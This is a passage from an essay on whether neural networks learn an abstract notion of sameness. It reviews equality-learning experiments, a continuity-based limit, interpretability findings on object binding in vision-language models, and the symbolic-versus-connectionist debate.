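In the first two codes, a new object or property switches on a unit that was always 0 in training, so the network uses untrained weights. In the last two, nearly every number in the list is non-zero for every object, so all the weights are trained. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) similarly reports that codes spread over many units allow partial generalization, while one-unit codes allow none.

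Geiger and colleagues then tested networks on items that never appeared in training. In the basic task, a network with one hidden layer received two vectors of ten numbers and had to classify them as same or different. Half the pairs were "same", and no pair appeared twice. The second task used sequences of the form ABA, with no incorrect examples. After receiving A, the network had to produce a different item and then A again. A fixed list of answers could not include new items, so the network output a vector, and the researchers took the nearest item as its answer.

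In the third task, the network received two pairs and had to decide whether they had the same relation, as in Lepori and colleagues' two-pair task. In the fourth experiment, the researchers trained a network on the basic task alone and then used it three times, once on each pair and once to compare the two results.

| Experiment | Training needed for high accuracy on new items | Effect of pretrained vectors |
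|---|---|---|
| Equality of two items | more than 1,000 examples | clearly faster |
| ABA sequences | tens of thousands of examples, with repeats | no clear benefit |
| Equality of two relations, trained directly | more than 20,000 examples | more than 10,000 examples needed |
| Equality of two relations, reusing the equality network | fewer than 2,000 further examples | slightly faster |

Random vectors were enough in every experiment, though pretraining usually made learning faster. The figures are averages over 20 runs with the best of many settings, so they show what these networks can learn but not how often a network with arbitrary settings would learn it.

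This is strong evidence that a network doesn't need a built-in "same" operation. But the new vectors came from the same kind of random process as the training vectors, so every component had already varied during training. In Marcus's terms, the new vectors may still lie inside the training space. The experiments are consistent with his result about untrained units and show that a different code avoids the problem.

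The networks also had an advantage that a vision network lacks. They received each object as a separate vector, and identical objects had identical vectors. Geiger and colleagues say it is an open question how to extend the result to two different images of one object.

### What the reused network compares

In the fourth experiment, the network did better than chance on pairs of pairs before any training on them. A worked example shows that it could do well without an abstract notion of sameness, although the result looks like evidence that it had learned one and could apply it to its own judgments.

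Geiger and colleagues give a simple solution to the basic task. The hidden units calculate the positive and negative parts of the difference between the two vectors, so they are all 0 for a "same" pair. The network adds them up and answers "same" if the total is below a threshold. Reusing this network on its own hidden units gives the following results:

| Pairs | Hidden activity | Comparison | Right answer |
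|---|---|---|---|
| same and same | 0 and 0 | same | same |
| same and different | 0 and not 0 | different | different |
| different and same | not 0 and 0 | different | different |
| different and different | two different patterns | different | same |

The network is right on three kinds of trial out of four, or 75%, although it never forms a label for "different". The trained networks did not fit this pattern exactly. With little or no extra training, they did well when the two pairs showed different relations and badly when they showed the same one. Trials with two "different" pairs remained the hardest, just as "different" samples were hardest for the baboons. The initial success of the reused network is therefore open to Penn and colleagues' objection that a subject may only be comparing amounts of difference. The later training, which brought the network close to perfect, must have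 taught it to treat larger and smaller differences alike.

The researchers also specified by hand that the network should judge the two pairs before comparing the results. They acknowledge this limitation, which matters for the argument of Hummel and Heaton, who consider the ability to combine relations into a larger structure essential.

### A limit that follows from continuity

Geiger and colleagues prove that their basic network can't compute equality correctly for all vectors. Its output changes smoothly with its input, so if it scores "same" higher than "different" for (*x*, *x*), it must also do so for (*x*, *x* + ε) when ε is small enough. More training can shrink the range of near misses that it labels "same" but can't eliminate it. The only exception is if an exact tie between the two outputs counts as "same".

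The proof uses only continuity, so it also applies to standard vision networks. A network with a fixed threshold has the same flaw as the 95% pixel rule, but it agrees with *S* on any test whose distinct items all differ by more than the threshold. Requiring such networks to judge sameness perfectly over all possible vectors is therefore too strict, and human vision would also fail that requirement because it can't detect arbitrarily small differences.

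### Symbol-like mechanisms in trained networks

Some researchers take the middle position that networks can develop symbol-like operations during training. Geiger and colleagues accept that a trained network may contain elements that play the same causal role as symbols. Lepori and colleagues' "same" and "different" directions are an example, since they work regardless of the pair's colours and shapes.

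Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked for a mechanism of this kind in Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model from Alibaba. They gave it a picture of several coloured shapes and a caption describing all but one, and the model had to describe the remaining shape. The model must track which colour belongs to which shape, so the task tests binding rather than sameness.

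The model seemed to work in two steps. Just before it answered, its activity in layers 19 and 20 grouped the pictures by where the missing object was, regardless of its features. From layer 23, the activity grouped them by the object's colour and shape. Assouel and colleagues identified attention heads that compute the location and other heads that use it to look up the features.

To test whether the location works as an index, the researchers measured the average difference in activity between objects at two positions. They then asked the model for one object's colour and swapped that object's index with another's by adding and subtracting this average. In the layers that contain the lookup heads, the swap made the model report the other object's colour, with success scores of 93% to 99%, but it worked much less well in earlier layers. The average came from many pictures with different objects,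 so the index doesn't depend on what the object is.

A weakened index also explains some errors. When the objects shared colours and shapes, accuracy fell from 99% to 89% on a 3 by 3 grid and from 79% to 59% on a 4 by 4 grid. Replacing the weakened index with a clearer one from the easier pictures raised accuracy to 94% and 70%, recovering about half of the loss.

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* examined five models from three families and found the same order, position first and features later. But most of the position information came from the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the image before the language part receives it. The language part also builds its own index, which plays a secondary role. Classifiers trained to read an object's position from its own patches could also read it from nearby background patches, and strengthening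 the position signal across the whole image corrected up to 55% of the models' errors on photographs of complex scenes.

These findings support part of the symbolic account. The index is independent of content, and the model can attach it to any of the objects tested, as Hummel and Heaton require of dynamic binding. But the index is a location in the image, which a vision encoder can obtain from its built-in position signals. This makes it less general than a variable that can stand for anything. A model could use the index to judge sameness by looking up and comparing the features at two locations, but neither study tested whether models do this.

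### One finding under both readings

Lepori and colleagues' transformer compared invented descriptions correctly when they were sums of familiar ones, but not when they were random numbers. If the network had an operation over variables in the strict sense, it should have compared the random numbers just as well. On the symbolic reading, the network therefore learned something narrower than sameness.

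A defender of the symbolic view could reply that real symbol systems also accept only certain values. A computer chip can compare any two patterns of 0s and 1s, but not voltages halfway between those for 0 and 1, and random numbers may be the equivalent of such voltages for the transformer. This reply is reasonable only if the defender specifies in advance which descriptions count as legitimate values, because otherwise any failure could be explained away.

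Connectionists would expect a limit of this kind, but they have to explain why Geiger and colleagues' networks handled new random vectors. The obvious explanation is that those networks had trained on random vectors, while the transformer had fine-tuned on 16 colours and 16 shapes. If so, the limit should widen when the transformer trains on many more colours and shapes. If it did not widen, the connectionist reading would be much less appealing.

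The finding therefore rules out both pure memorisation and an unlimited operation in this network. The network's limit seems to depend on its training, which slightly favours the connectionist account of how it learned. The finding provides little evidence about whether human minds use variables or whether another network could learn an operation without this limit.

### How far human judgments reach

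The transformer's limit is evidence of a difference between networks and people only if people don't have a similar limit. People do seem to generalize far beyond their examples in some cases. Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of made-up sentences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga na ga", or with the pattern ABB. The infants then listened longer to sentences of new syllables that broke the pattern they had heard. Infants could also distinguish AAB from ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition, so they weren't just noticing that a syllable was repeated.

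Marcus himself gives an example of a human generalization that stays local. Subjects used a computer mouse to point at targets while the experimenters secretly altered the feedback at one or two locations. The subjects corrected their pointing most at those locations and progressively less further away. Marcus concludes that researchers have to study each ability separately to find out whether people extend it to all new items or only to similar ones.

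The evidence on how people judge sameness comes from objects they can see. Nobody has replaced the activity in a person's visual system with random values and asked for a judgment, so we have no human result to compare with the transformer's failure. People can also reason in words that *x* equals *x* whatever *x* is, without perceiving anything. This ability seems unlimited, but it may not be the one they use to compare two shapes at a glance. A fair comparison would ask people and networks to judge the same objects, including very unfamiliar ones.

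### Function, algorithm and the word "symbolic"

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up which function a system computes, which algorithm it uses, and whether that algorithm deserves to be called symbolic. Three simple devices show how the answers can come apart:

| Device | Function | Algorithm | Symbolic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of every training pair | *S* on those pairs, nothing elsewhere | look up the pair | no, according to Marcus |
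| Network that adds up differences | *S* on items that differ by more than its threshold | subtract, add, compare with the threshold | disputed |
| Computer chip that compares two 8-digit binary numbers | *S* on all 65,536 pairs | compare each digit, then combine the results | yes, on most definitions |

Behavioural tests can test which function a system computes, but they can't fully determine which algorithm it uses. A lookup table with 65,536 entries would give the same answers as the chip, so only evidence from inside the two devices could tell them apart.

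Once researchers know which function a network computes and which algorithm it uses, whether to call the network symbolic is mostly a question of wording. Marcus points out that a network with the right weights for copying has essentially the same wiring as a chip that copies, and he would say that the network implements a rule. Geiger and colleagues describe their networks as non-symbolic but accept that others might call them symbolic, and they consider the dispute largely terminological.

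The word "symbolic" matters more when it is used as an explanation. Geiger and colleagues argue that if passing a sameness test proved that an animal had symbols, bees and newborn babies would have them too, and the theory would no longer explain why some versions of the task are so much harder than others. A tester can avoid this problem by reporting the range of items and the evidence about the algorithm, and using the label only if it leads to a further prediction.

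### Evidence that each side would accept

A single experiment could refute Marcus's claim about networks. An ordinary network with several units for each item would have to learn a relation while one property never varies, then immediately apply the relation to that property. Its architecture must not treat the units alike by design, and its earlier training must not have taught it to compare that property. The transformer trained on grey silhouettes meets some of these conditions, but not the one about earlier training.

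Marcus also makes a claim about people, which no network can refute. If a network did generalize freely, he would still ask whether it had found an alternative to operations over variables or a way of implementing them. To change his mind, researchers would have to show that people don't generalize freely in the cases where he thinks they do, for example that infants recognize ABA patterns only in syllables similar to the ones they heard.

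Hummel and Heaton's account suggests a test with more levels of comparison. A network could learn to compare two items, then two pairs of items, and then be tested on comparing two sets of pairs without further training. If it can use any judgment as the input to another, the extra level should add little difficulty. If it needs thousands of new examples for each level, it has probably learned each comparison separately. Geiger and colleagues connected the parts of their network by hand, but in this test the network would have to succeed without that help.

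Geiger and colleagues' networks learned equality by the standard they set, which was to test on items that share nothing with the training items. The strongest evidence against their view would be an equality task that people learn but that networks with random or pretrained vectors cannot learn with any amount of training. They concede that their networks need far more examples than people do in similar experiments. This gap is the symbolic side's best remaining argument from human learning, unless pretraining can close it, as Geiger and colleagues hope.
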